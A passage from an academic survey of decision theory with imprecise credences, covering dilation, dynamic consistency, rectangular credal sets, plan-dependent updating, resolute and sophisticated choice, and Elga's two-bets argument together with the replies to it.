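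But ignoring the answer is a problem if she also cares about U. After hearing "match", she would still pay up to 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. If she follows maximin, she would pay no more than 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 if U is true, though she now knows that the two tickets win in exactly the same circumstances. Ignoring the answer seems more defensible if she will only ever have to bet on H.

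### Which rules require the payment

Bradley and Steele present the problem as a conflict between three claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise credences are rationally permissible, and every plausible decision theory for imprecise credences allows such payments. They respond by distinguishing theories that require the payment from theories that merely permit it. They defend a permissive rule they call the non-dominated-set (NDS) rule, and prove that it never requires an agent to pay. It sometimes permits her to pay, but they note that, given earlier results, no other rule does better.

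In Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, the NDS rule appears as a sequential version of maximality. Extending maximality to a decision tree takes some care. After looking, the agent may either bet or decline, so at the start she can't treat looking as equivalent to one of these options. Molinari's suggestion is to treat it as a set containing both, and to compare sets. One set rules out another only if, under every function in the credal set:

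- each option in the worse set has lower expected utility than some option in the better set, and
- each option in the better set has higher expected utility than some option in the worse set.

In the coin example, looking gives her two options, worth 0.1 and 0, while paying gives her a single option worth 0.05. She may do either, because paying is worth more than looking and then declining the bet, but less than looking and then betting. Molinari gets the same result for a bet on a fair coin that wins $100 or loses $90. The bet is worth $5 before the evidence, and a small enough payment to avoid looking is permissible but not mandatory.

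Comparing the sets ignores how likely she is to bet after looking. If she knows from experience that she turns down bets whose value could be negative, looking is worth nothing to her, and paying 0.05 is better under every function. The same holds if a further principle requires her to decline after looking, either because she follows Levi in taking the more secure of two E-admissible options or because Bewley's inertia applies and her status quo is not to bet.

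| Rule | After looking | Paying 0.05 not to look |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | She must decline | Required |
| Maximality | She may bet or decline | Permitted |
| E-admissibility alone | She may bet or decline | Permitted |
| E-admissibility, then security | She must decline | Required |
| Bewley's preferences with inertia | She must decline | Required |

The table applies to an agent who foresees her later choice when the rule determines it and has no firm expectation about it otherwise. Because only two options remain after she looks, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same ones.

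Bradley and Steele seem right that a rule that permits a bad plan is better than one that demands it. But this doesn't help much if we want a plan representation, because an agent who pays when the rule permits it still behaves in a way that no probability function fits. An agent who looks and then bets, whatever the answer, can be represented by any function in her set with u from 0.4 to 0.6.

Even if not looking is free, maximality permits her to look and then decline the bet after either answer. This is odd, because before looking she strictly preferred betting to not betting. After a match, the bet on H is equivalent to a bet on U at a cost of 0.4, and after a mismatch, to a bet against U at the same cost. Before she looks, the plan to bet only after a match is worth 0.5(u − 0.4), and the plan to bet only after a mismatch is worth 0.5(0.6 − u). Either value could be negative, but they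 add up to 0.1 whatever u is.

This case has the same structure as Elga's two bets on rain, except that the agent will receive only one of the two offers, and the answer determines which. The agent's preferences are still dynamically consistent, because she also had no preference in advance between betting only after a match and never betting.

### Losing an opinion without a credal set

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2009 that dilation is a reason to reject imprecise credences. The agent knows before she looks that her probabilities for H will range from 0.1 to 0.9 afterwards, when she will have more evidence. If she should defer to her better-informed self, she should adopt that range immediately. But then she would be ignoring her knowledge that the coin is fair.

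According to Eva and Stern in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, this difficulty also arises for agents without credal sets. They don't assume that an agent has credences of any kind, only that she makes some judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in this as in that". She may have no judgement about some pairs of propositions. When she learns E, she compares propositions A and B as she previously compared "A and E" with "B and E".

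Suppose she is equally confident in H and not-H, has no comparative judgement about U and not-U, and would remain equally confident in H and not-H after hearing "match". A contradiction follows in a few steps:

- By the updating rule, she must already be equally confident in "H and U" and in "neither H nor U", since these are the two ways to get a match.
- Adding the case "U but not H" to both sides makes her equally confident in U and not-H.
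- Adding the case "H but not U" to both sides of the first comparison makes her equally confident in H and not-U.
- Since she is equally confident in H and not-H, she must also be equally confident in U and not-U, which contradicts the assumption that she has no judgement about them.

The same reasoning applies to "mismatch", so she will lose her judgement about the coin whichever answer she hears. Eva and Stern show that if we reject the step of adding the same case to both sides, then on plausible further assumptions she loses that judgement when she learns only whether U is true, which is harder to accept.

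Eva and Stern see three serious ways to respond. The agent could give up matching her confidence in H to its known chance, compare U with not-U despite having no evidence about them, or deny that she must always defer to what she knows she will think later. They don't choose between these, but they point out that only the third guarantees that her judgements reflect the difference between a coin she knows to be fair and a proposition she knows nothing about. They also suggest that disregarding a later self is less bad when that self has no definite opinion, since there is then no advice to ignore. But the later self may have no opinion because she knows more.

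James Joyce had a different defence, which Eva and Stern find only partly persuasive. After a match, every function gives H the same probability as U, while after a mismatch every function gives it the same probability as not-U. The range for H is the same in both cases, but the states of belief are different, and the agent doesn't know in advance which one she will be in. On this view, she has no single later opinion to adopt now.

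Eva and Stern's result covers only some cases of dilation. If the agent knows only that the coin favours heads, in an otherwise identical example, her credal set can still dilate until she no longer considers heads more likely than tails. An agent who makes only comparative judgements can continue to judge heads more likely without violating Eva and Stern's basic norms. Their reply also concerns belief and includes no decision rule, so it doesn't defend paying to avoid the evidence.

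Molinari defends imprecise agents by defining deference in terms of preferences between gambles. An agent finds a gamble desirable if it has positive expected value under every function in her credal set. She trusts her informed self if, supposing that her informed self would find a gamble desirable, she finds it desirable too. Molinari proves that every agent who conditions her credal set has this trust, provided that every function in the set gives each possibility positive probability. This holds because a gamble that has positive expected value given each of several answers also has positive expected value given that one of them is correct.

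This is like a sealed box that contains the bet on H unless the informed self strictly prefers to decline, in which case it is empty. In the coin example, an agent with Bewley's preferences never strictly prefers to decline, so her box always contains the bet and is worth 0.1 to her. A maximin agent's informed self strictly prefers to decline after either answer, so her box is always empty, and beforehand she would rather have the bet.

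## Repairs in economics and computer science, 1999 to 2021

A maximin agent values the bet on the fair coin at 0.1 before she hears whether H and U match, and at −0.3 after either answer. She would be dynamically consistent if she lowered her earlier valuation to match the later one, or raised the later one to match the earlier. Economists have worked out both possibilities in detail. Other authors leave her preferences inconsistent and ask how she should act on them.

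### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, bring the earlier valuation down by enlarging the agent's credal set. Suppose she will learn which of the propositions E₁, …, Eₖ is true. From any members P₀, P₁, …, Pₖ of her set, whether or not they differ, one can build the function

Q = P₀(E₁)P₁(· | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₖ)Pₖ(· | Eₖ).

Q's probabilities for the news come from P₀, and its probabilities given Eᵢ come from Pᵢ. A set is rectangular if it contains every such function. With several rounds of news, the condition applies to each round.

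The credal set in the coin example is not rectangular. Combining u = 0.1 after a match with u = 0.9 after a mismatch produces a probability function that gives H probability 0.1 after either answer, and no member of the set does that.

To see why rectangularity helps, write L(x) for the lowest expected utility of plan x over the set, and L(x | Eᵢ) for its lowest expected utility given Eᵢ. In a rectangular set, one function can combine the worst case after E₁ with the worst case after E₂, and so on. So

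L(x) = the lowest value, over P₀ in the set, of P₀(E₁)L(x | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₖ)L(x | Eₖ).

If L(x | Eᵢ) is at least as high as L(y | Eᵢ) for every i, then L(x) is at least as high as L(y), because none of the weights is negative. An agent who will prefer x to y whatever she learns therefore can't prefer y now. In other sets, L(x) can be higher than the formula gives, because there may be no single function that is worst after every answer, as with the coin.

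The formula also lets the agent solve a decision tree from the end backwards, without comparing whole plans. At each final choice, she finds the option with the highest L and records its value. She then steps back to the news that leads there and averages the recorded values, using the least favourable probabilities for that news.

Epstein and Schneider also prove a converse. Suppose an agent has maximin preferences at every point of the tree, and every probability function in her set gives positive probability to everything she might learn. Then she is dynamically consistent if and only if her set is rectangular and she conditions each function in it. They regard this as the counterpart of the familiar result that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if and only if she conditions her single probability function.

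### What the enlargement costs

Any credal set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the coin example, every function gives a match probability 0.5, so the functions in the enlarged set give H a probability of

0.5u₁ + 0.5(1 − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ can each be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of H therefore runs from 0.1 to 0.9 before the agent has heard anything. The bet on H now has a lowest expected value of −0.3 at the start, so she refuses it from the outset, just as she would after either answer.

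This makes her consistent, but she gives up a bet that was worth 0.1 under every function in her original set, and she no longer treats the coin as fair, although she knows it is. Her attitude to the coin also depends on what she expects to hear. If nobody were going to tell her about the match, she would not need to enlarge her original set and would take the bet.

The tree in which she can pay not to look raises another difficulty, because there she chooses whether to hear about the match. Epstein and Schneider assume that what the agent learns, and when, is fixed in advance. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that this makes her knowledge independent of her choices. If she uses the enlarged set for both branches, she has no reason to pay, because she would refuse the bet even without looking.

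Ellsberg's urn shows that the enlargement can also reverse preferences. Epstein and Schneider let the probability of black run from 1/6 to 1/2 and suppose that the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. (Their ambiguous colours are blue and green.) The lowest chance of winning each bet is then:

| Bet | Wins on | Original set | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| II | Black | 1/6 | 1/6 |
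| III | Red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |

With the original set, she has Ellsberg's preferences. With the enlarged set, she still prefers I to II but now prefers III to IV, and so gives up the preference that made her inconsistent. She knows that a third of the balls are red, but the enlarged set contains probabilities for red from 1/5 to 5/9. Epstein and Schneider concede that Ellsberg's preference for IV is intuitive here and conclude that dynamic consistency can be problematic in some settings.

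The example becomes more troubling if black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares a bet on red with a bet on black or yellow for the same prize. Every function in the original set gives the first bet a 1/3 chance of winning and the second a 2/3 chance. Yet with the enlarged set, the lowest chance is 1/9 for the first bet and 0 for the second, so a maximin agent prefers to bet on red. The paper accepts this reversal as reflecting the ambiguity that the expected news adds. This seems a serious drawback, because the agent has no doubt about either chance when she chooses.

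The same paper offers a rationale for the enlargement that treats each function as the opinion of an expert with a veto. The agent adds as many experts as she can without widening the range of opinion about the news, or about anything else after she learns the news. The result is the smallest rectangular set containing the original. This explains why she should choose that set if she wants to be consistent without dismissing any of her experts, but the new experts may hold opinions that none of the original experts share.

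Epstein and Schneider offer another defence, which distinguishes the set of probability functions an agent thinks possible from the set that represents her preferences. Only the second set incorporates her backward reasoning. On this view, she can still believe that the coin is fair while choosing as if it might not be. But then her only reason for refusing a favourable bet now is that she would refuse it later.

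In other cases, a rectangular set is the natural starting point. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by one at each step, and the agent thinks the probability of an upward move is between 0.25 and 0.75 each time, whatever has happened so far. Epstein and Schneider call this an ambiguous random walk. The agent's opinions about the next step already determine a rectangular set, as would any other opinions about the next step.

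An agent with these opinions never learns anything about the next probability, however many moves she sees. Halpern and Leung describe a similar problem with a coin whose unknown bias is between 0.25 and 0.75. If each probability function in the set specifies one bias and treats the tosses as independent, conditioning on 100 tosses changes none of the biases. Epstein and Schneider can avoid this by letting the range for the next step depend on what has happened, but the agent then has to specify how the range depends on it.

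Rectangularity doesn't carry over easily to every model of ambiguity aversion. In the smooth ambiguity model, the agent assigns weights to the functions in her set and averages a transformation of the expected utilities they give, instead of considering only the lowest. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find a similar condition under which such an agent satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism, but the condition holds in fewer cases than one might expect.

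### Updating to fit the plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep the earlier preferences and change the later ones. Their agent chooses a plan by maximin with her original credal set. When she learns something, she conditions only some of the functions in the set and picks them so that her plan remains best.

In Hanany and Klibanoff's version of the urn, with the colours renamed to match Ellsberg's, red has probability 1/3 and black has a probability from 1/4 to 5/12. If the agent conditioned every probability function in her set on "not yellow", the probability of red would range from 4/9 to 4/7, and she would abandon her plan to pick black when yellow pays. Under their least restrictive rule, she keeps only the probabilities of red from 1/2 to 4/7 in the tree where she planned to pick red, and only those from 4/9 to 1/2 in the tree where she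 planned to pick black.

She could satisfy both plans by giving red a probability of exactly 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding an option that pays 19/36 on red or black. In advance, she still plans to pick red when yellow pays nothing and black when yellow pays 1. But to keep to these plans, she must give red a probability of at least 19/36 in the first tree and at most 17/36 in the second. Her updated opinion must therefore depend on the tree, even though she has learned the same thing about the same urn in both.

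The coin example gives a similar result. The agent's best plan is to bet after either answer, which is worth 0.1. After a match, the bet is favourable if u is at least 0.4, so she drops every function with u below 0.4. After a mismatch, she drops every function with u above 0.6. In both cases her probabilities for H then range from 0.4 to 0.9, and she takes the bet. She has no reason to pay to avoid the answer, and until she hears it she still treats the coin as fair.

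A match is no evidence about U, since it has probability 0.5 whatever u is. Yet she drops the low values of u because they would make her planned bet look bad. This seems backwards as an account of how someone should respond to evidence. It is easier to accept if the functions she retains describe how she will choose, but then we learn little from them about what she believes.

For consistency, Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the agent not prefer another available plan to the one she chose. They prove that maximin preferences cannot, in general, satisfy stronger requirements. For example, suppose yellow pays 1, and she can have any mixture of an option paying 1 on red and 2 on black with an option paying 3 on red and 0 on black. In advance, she strictly prefers the even mixture, which pays 2 on red and 1 on black. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she will stick to it only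 if her lowest probability for red is exactly 1/2. But then she is indifferent between it and another available mixture, which pays 1.5 on both red and black.

Hanany and Klibanoff also show that the updating has to depend on the menu, though it need not depend on which of several equally good plans she adopted. If her set is rectangular, their least restrictive rules keep every function in it, so the two repairs agree. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom 2011) turns the method into algorithms for calculating the updated beliefs.

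Menu dependence is more familiar in rules that minimise regret. An option's regret in a state is how far its utility falls short of the highest utility that any option on the menu would have given in that state. Halpern and Leung ask whether the menu should still include plans that the agent has already passed up. If it does and she learns nothing new, the highest utility in each state stays the same, so she never reverses her preferences. If the menu leaves those plans out, she may procrastinate, planning each day to start work tomorrow. When she does learn something new, keeping the forgone plans on the menu is necessary for consistency but not sufficient. One sufficient condition resembles rectangularity.

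### Acting on inconsistent preferences

An agent who keeps her inconsistent preferences can still make sophisticated choices. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) characterises sophisticated choice by one person's initial preferences over decision trees, whereas the usual account treats it as a game between her earlier and later selves. In the coin example, she values the tree in which she hears the answer at 0, because she expects to decline the bet. Removing the option to bet would leave that value unchanged, while removing the option to decline would raise it to 0.1. Her initial preferences between trees can therefore reveal her later preferences between options. She can still end up with a beaten plan, however, and she will still pay 0.05 to avoid the answer.

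In Jaffray's 1999 paper, *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities*, the agent's selves agree on an unbeaten plan, so her choices can differ from her preferences. Jaffray argues that this is compatible with the idea that choices reveal preferences. An observer would presumably have to learn her preferences from choices that no plan governs. In the coin example, an unbeaten plan cannot include paying 0.05, but it can include hearing the answer and then declining the bet, because a person who bets loses 0.4 if H is false.

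Resolute maximin is more definite, since the agent adopts the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest and sticks to it. In a 2011 computer science paper, *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard show what she gains, using another tree based on Ellsberg's urn. After a fair coin toss, she guesses red or black if the coin landed heads, and red or yellow if it landed tails. A correct guess pays 1 for black or yellow, and slightly less, 1 − ε, for red.

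If she solves the tree backwards, she picks red whether the coin lands heads or tails, because black and yellow might each have no chance of winning. Her lowest expected payoff is then (1 − ε)/3. Planning to pick black on heads and yellow on tails gives her an expected payoff of 1/3, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. This plan is better under every probability function in her set, but she would prefer to abandon it once the coin had landed.

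The agent could also compromise between her selves at different choice points by weighing how much each would regret a plan. In a 2015 workshop talk, Fargier and colleagues suggested measuring regret separately at each choice point, then choosing the plan that best balances these regrets overall.

### Computing a plan

Resolute maximin is hard to compute, because the agent can't simply work backwards. Fargier and colleagues prove that even finding the lowest expected utility of one given plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large trees. They do this by converting a standard logic problem into a tree. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "x or y or not-z". Each variable becomes a chance event whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The tree selects a clause at random and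 gives utility 1 if every part of that clause turns out false, and 0 otherwise. The lowest expected utility is 0 exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

The difficulty arises when an event appears in more than one branch and must have the same probability in each. If the probabilities at each chance point can vary independently of those elsewhere, the tree is "separable", which has the same effect as rectangularity. The agent can then work backwards, solving a small optimisation problem at each chance point.

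For other trees, Fargier and colleagues first discard every plan that another plan beats under all the functions in the set, and then compare the lowest expected utilities of those that remain. This takes much longer. In their tests, a separable tree with about 2.1 million nodes took 43 seconds on average, while non-separable trees with about 2,000 nodes and 11 random variables took 409 seconds, even when each probability was known to within 0.01. When the ranges were 0.5 wide, the program failed to finish within 1,000 seconds with as few as five variables. In smaller trees of about 500 nodes, the number of plans to compare rose from 2 to 159 as the ranges widened from 0.01 to 0.5. The tests left out constraints that make an event equally probable in different branches, so they do not cover the tree with the urn.

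The first stage works because of a result by Nathan Huntley and Matthias Troffaes. They studied a form of backward induction in which the agent keeps a set of permitted plans at each point, instead of a single value. They showed that if every probability function gives positive probability to each piece of news, this method gives exactly the plans she would permit if she compared whole plans at the start. This holds for maximality and E-admissibility, but not for maximin.

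Under maximality, the agent can safely discard part of a plan early if another continuation is better under every function, given what she would know at that point. Replacing that part would improve the whole plan under every function, so discarding it never removes a permitted plan. In a finite tree, every plan that is not permitted is worse under every function than some permitted plan, so the comparison at the start removes any that remain.

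With E-admissibility, a plan that is best under some function p survives, because each of its continuations is best under p given the news that leads to it. A plan that isn't best under any function loses, under each function, to some plan that survives. With maximin, the agent in the coin example discards betting both after a match and after a mismatch, so the plan she would have chosen at the start never reaches the final comparison.

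This agreement holds only if she keeps track of whole plans. In the coin example, maximality permits the plan to bet only after a match and the plan to bet only after a mismatch, so whichever answer she gets, one of these plans has her decline. If she considers only the point she has reached, she may therefore decline whatever the answer, but no permitted plan has her decline in both cases.

### When one function fits the behaviour

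The minimax argument for maximin choices from convex menus also works when the options are plans. If the agent can choose any mixture of plans, and her credal set is closed and convex, then her maximin plan is best under some function in the set. Every continuation of her plan is also best under that function after conditioning, so the function gives her a plan representation for that tree. The table assumes that these conditions hold and that the tree has finitely many plans before mixing.

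| Repair | Does one function fit a whole tree? | Does the same function fit different trees? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin with a rectangular set | Yes, one in the enlarged set | Not in general |
| Plan-dependent updating | Yes, one in the original set | Not in general |
| Resolute maximin | Yes, one in the original set | Not in general |
| Sophisticated maximin | Not in general | Not in general |
| Selves agreeing on an unbeaten plan | Yes, but perhaps one outside the set | Not in general |
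| E-admissibility applied to whole plans | Yes, one in the original set | Not in general |

Without mixtures, only E-admissibility guarantees a representation. If the agent must pick one of the rain tickets A, B and C and no news will arrive, rectangularity places no restriction on her credal set. Under maximin she still picks C, even though no probability function gives C the highest expected utility.

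In the coin example, the agent with a rectangular set refuses the bet before and after the answer, which fits a function that gives H a probability of 0.1 throughout. In another tree, she also refuses a bet against H on the same terms. The first refusal requires a probability for H of at most 0.4 and the second requires at least 0.6, so no single probability fits both. If one tree let her take both bets, she would do so and gain 0.2 for certain. Rectangularity therefore coordinates her choices within a tree but not between trees.

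Resolute maximin and plan-dependent updating lead to the same behaviour. The resolute agent carries out her plan even though she would now prefer something else, while Hanany and Klibanoff's agent adjusts her beliefs so that she has no such preference. In the urn example with the extra option, both act as if the probability of red, given that the ball isn't yellow, were at least 19/36 in one tree and at most 17/36 in the other.

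### Are the preferences worth repairing?

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that the need for such repairs counts against the preferences themselves. If Ellsberg's choices are rational, they said, then it can also be rational to turn down free information or let sunk costs affect a decision. They added that models of ambiguity aversion have no useful account of updating, so the sets of functions in them are not really beliefs. In their view, people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a sensible habit of being wary of unknown odds, which someone else can often manipulate outside the laboratory.

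Siniscalchi replied in print that refusing information reflects a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. Information has positive value in itself, but receiving it can leave the agent unable to commit to a plan. This seems right about the coin, where the answer would not harm her if she could commit to betting. It explains why she pays, given what she would choose later, but it does not show that she ought to choose that way.

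The objection about sunk costs applies most directly to plan-dependent updating. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, she can no longer receive what yellow would have paid, yet that payoff still changes her probabilities for red and black. Machina would reply that someone with non-separable preferences has no reason to ignore the risks she has already borne. The objection about beliefs also applies to rectangular sets, since the agent's probabilities for the coin depend on what she expects to hear. Epstein and Schneider distinguish beliefs from the set that represents preferences, but to answer the objection this way is to accept that the enlarged set does not consist of beliefs.

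### What people do

Nobody with Ellsberg's preferences can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism in the urn trees, so experimenters have used the urn to find out which one people give up. In a dynamic version of the three-colour experiment, published in 2012, Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort found that subjects acted in line with consequentialism more often than with dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues used a variation on the same urn and had subjects choose both before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, as expected-utility maximisers would, while most ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied only consequentialism.

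A change of mind does not show whether the person expected it. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) reports an experiment designed to separate people who plan for their later choices from those who don't. More than half of the subjects did not fit expected utility with Bayesian updating. Of those who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, some were naive and very few were resolute. Most of these people therefore seem to anticipate their own inconsistency and plan around it, as the agent who pays to avoid the answer does. Sophisticated choice is the only way of choosing in the table that can leave a single tree without a representing function even when every mixture of plans is available.

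## Elga's two-bets argument and the replies, 2010 to 2019

The agent who pays to avoid hearing about a coin gets into difficulty because of how she would react to news. Elga's two bets on rain cause difficulty without any news. An agent who knows that both offers are coming, and whose credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8, may still refuse both and miss a sure $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has no imprecise credences at all. His argument has five premises:

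1. Anyone who allows imprecise credences owes us an acceptable rule for choosing with them.
2. A perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet.
3. Permissive rules let her refuse both.
4. Strict rules set an exact price for every bet, which removes the point of having imprecise credences.
5. Global rules, which coordinate her choices over time, either change her opinion without evidence or make her second choice depend on a past that no longer affects the money at stake.

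If every possible rule is permissive, strict or global, no acceptable rule remains.

Refusing both bets is the only one of her four plans that no probability function makes best. So in this tree, the second premise is equivalent to requiring her to have a plan representation. Elga admits that he has no further argument for this premise. He asks readers to imagine someone who cares only about money, knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, and refuses both, and to agree that she has made a mistake.

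Elga claims only that a rational person must have exact credences. His conclusion allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different credences. One could be 18% confident that the stranger's next object will be toothpaste and the other 91%.

### Permissive, strict and global rules

E-admissibility lets the agent refuse both bets, because refusing A can maximise expected utility under one probability function in her set and refusing B under another. Seidenfeld had already considered such an agent in 1984. He had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2, and replied that he was "sure that cowards may be rational".

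The midpoint rule is Elga's example of a strict rule. Under this rule, an agent whose credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 must value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. It seems odd that evidence too vague to fix a probability should determine an exact price.

Elga originally thought that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise credences. He withdraws this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) and credits the correction to the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose one of three teams will win a tournament, and the agent's set contains three probability functions, each of which gives a different team a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. Each team's midpoint is 40%, so if she judges each ticket separately, she will pay up to $40 for a $100 ticket on each team. She could then spend $120 on three tickets that together pay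 only $100. Elga says this makes the midpoint rule even worse than he had claimed.

*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) describes a strict rule without this defect. The agent picks one credence function from her set and uses it for every decision. She then has both a ranking representation and a plan representation in every tree. But, as Cian Dorr objected, it is hard to say how she differs from someone who has that precise credence.

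Under the narrowing rule, one of three global rules Elga considers, an agent who acts drops from her set every probability function that doesn't support the action. If she refuses bet A, her range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and she then accepts bet B. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, and someone who puts on a suede jacket would have to become confident that it will stay dry, though choosing clothes gives neither of them evidence about the weather. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule of updating to fit a plan faces much the same objection.

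Under the planning rule, Sally's opinion stays the same, but when she refuses bet A she forms a plan to accept bet B and later carries it out. The sequence rule allows her to refuse either bet but not both. Elga compares Sally's choice about B when she has just refused A with her choice when she was never offered A. In both situations, she has the same beliefs about the rain and stands to win or lose the same money. Since she cares about nothing else, Elga argues, rationality can't require her to accept B in only one of them. If Sally disliked breaking plans, that would be a reason to keep them, but by assumption she doesn't. A bare rule against breaking plans therefore seems to Elga no better than a rule against breaking mirrors.

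All three global rules restore a plan representation here because they forbid refusing both bets. Under the sequence rule, however, it is hard to tell Sally what to do if she has refused A and is then offered B. She may refuse B considered by itself, but doing so would complete the forbidden pair.

The argument also raises a difficulty for Elga's own second premise. He criticises a pair of choices made at different times, but he rejects the planning and sequence rules because, he says, the first choice is irrelevant by the time of the second. An agent with precise credences can avoid the pair he criticises while treating her first choice as irrelevant to her second, because her probability already settles how she should respond to each bet. Someone who wants to keep imprecise credences has to find another way to meet both demands, or reject one.

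### Accepting that she may refuse both

Levi rejects the second premise. He can treat the offers as he treated the two urn bets, letting the agent use a different function for each. Elga reports two reasons for this. Levi thinks this freedom follows unavoidably from allowing indeterminate probabilities, which he finds overwhelmingly plausible. He also thinks requiring the same function throughout would impose "an excessive rigidity" on an agent's probability judgments over time.

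Levi therefore rejects the demand for a plan representation and requires only that each choice have a one-choice representation. This position is consistent, but it is less convincing when the agent knows that B will be offered. She can notice that the two bets together pay $5 without changing her judgment between the offers, so asking her to take account of this doesn't seem excessively rigid.

Levi's theory doesn't always let her refuse both bets. Elga notes that the result depends on what other considerations she uses to choose among E-admissible options. Suppose she prefers the option with the higher minimum expected utility. She will then refuse B if she has refused A, but if she has accepted A, she will accept B to secure the $5. If she foresees this at the first offer, she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and accepting A has the higher expected utility on every function in her set.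 The same combination of rules required her to pay to avoid evidence about the coin, so its performance depends heavily on the decision tree.

### Looking ahead to the second offer

Maximin leads to the same result. Elga claimed in his 2010 paper that maximin could let the agent refuse both bets, but he retracted this in his 2012 corrections, after correspondence with Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He also corrected a passage where he had confused Sally's two situations.

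To see why maximin requires her to accept both, start with bet B:

- If she has refused A, accepting B could be worth as little as −$7.50 and refusing it is worth nothing, so she refuses.
- If she has accepted A, accepting B gives her $5 for certain and refusing it leaves her with a bet that could be worth as little as −$5, so she accepts.

At the first offer, she can predict that accepting A will lead to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing. She therefore accepts both bets, as an expected-utility maximiser with any p from 0.4 to 0.6 could. A naive or resolute maximin agent would do the same, because accepting both is the plan with the best worst case.

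Elga now objects to maximin for other reasons, including that it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. That is a serious objection, but the two-bets argument was meant to rule out every theory of choice with imprecise credences, and it doesn't rule out maximin.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, examines what the agent has to know for this reasoning to work. In his reading of Elga's principle, she knows that she will face the second choice, and her opinion about rain doesn't change. Chandler proposes a weaker principle, which applies only if she is also certain that:

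- she will choose rationally at the second offer,
- her credal set is what it is,
- her opinion about rain will not change, and
- she will remember what she did about A.

She must also actually remember it. Chandler proves that maximin satisfies this weaker principle whatever the agent's credal set.

An agent with a precise credence doesn't need most of these assumptions. If her p is at most 0.4, she should accept A whatever she expects to do about B, because accepting A has an expected value of at least $5 either way, while refusing it has an expected value of at most $0. If her p is above 0.4, she will accept B when it comes. Chandler proves in an appendix that precise agents satisfy Elga's stronger principle.

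By contrast, the maximin agent's choice about A depends on how likely she thinks she is to accept B afterwards. Suppose she expects to refuse B if she refuses A, and assigns probability r to accepting B if she accepts A. The lowest expected value of accepting A is then 5r − 5(1 − r) = 10r − 5 dollars, so she accepts A only if r is at least 0.5. If r is lower, she refuses both bets. So if the second premise is meant to cover people who can't predict their own choices, maximin violates it after all.

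Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to prefer the stronger principle. A rule against choosing dominated options doesn't provide one, because it doesn't by itself forbid refusing both bets. Accepting both is better than refusing both whether or not it rains, but the agent never chooses between those two plans. She decides about A before deciding about B, and by the time she is offered B she can no longer change her answer about A.

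The weaker principle still rules out E-admissibility and maximality. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever she does about A. At p = 0.8, refusing A is worth $5 to her, because she might go on to accept B, while accepting A is worth $0. E-admissibility therefore permits her to refuse A. It also permits her to refuse B when it is offered, since B is a bad bet at p = 0.1. Chandler suggests that a good argument for the weaker principle would support maximin over these more permissive rules. His reply therefore restores a plan representation in this tree for some imprecise agents, but leaves open whether the others need one.

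Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without those assumptions. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, reports that Bradley and Steele point out similar puzzles for people with imprecise values, even if their credences are precise.

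Suppose someone can't say whether a concert ticket is worth more or less to her than two museum passes, or whether a museum pass is worth more or less than two concert tickets. She has one of each. One friend offers her two passes for her ticket, and then another offers two tickets for a pass. Accepting both swaps would leave her with an extra ticket and an extra pass, but she may refuse each one because she can't compare the goods. Few people would conclude that she must have had an exact rate of exchange between concerts and museums. Bradley and Steele think we should be equally reluctant to give up imprecise credences. Their argument challenges the step from the missed $5 to the conclusion about belief, so it doesn't require the agent to have a plan representation. Elga could reply that rationality requires exact values too, but he would then be defending a much stronger claim.

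### A safe first step, and a game without one

Sud accepts all of Elga's requirements and tries to meet them. As he states them, a rule must let an imprecise agent differ from every precise one, forbid refusing both bets, and treat bet B the same whether the agent has refused A or was never offered A. Elga rejects global rules because they are backward-looking. Sud's rule, Forward Looking, has the agent consider only what she can do from now on.

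The agent starts with the sequences of choices still open to her, and calls a sequence admissible if it is best under at least one credence function in her set. She may choose an action only if it is part of an admissible sequence. If some available actions could lead to an inadmissible sequence through later permissible choices and others could not, she must choose one that could not.

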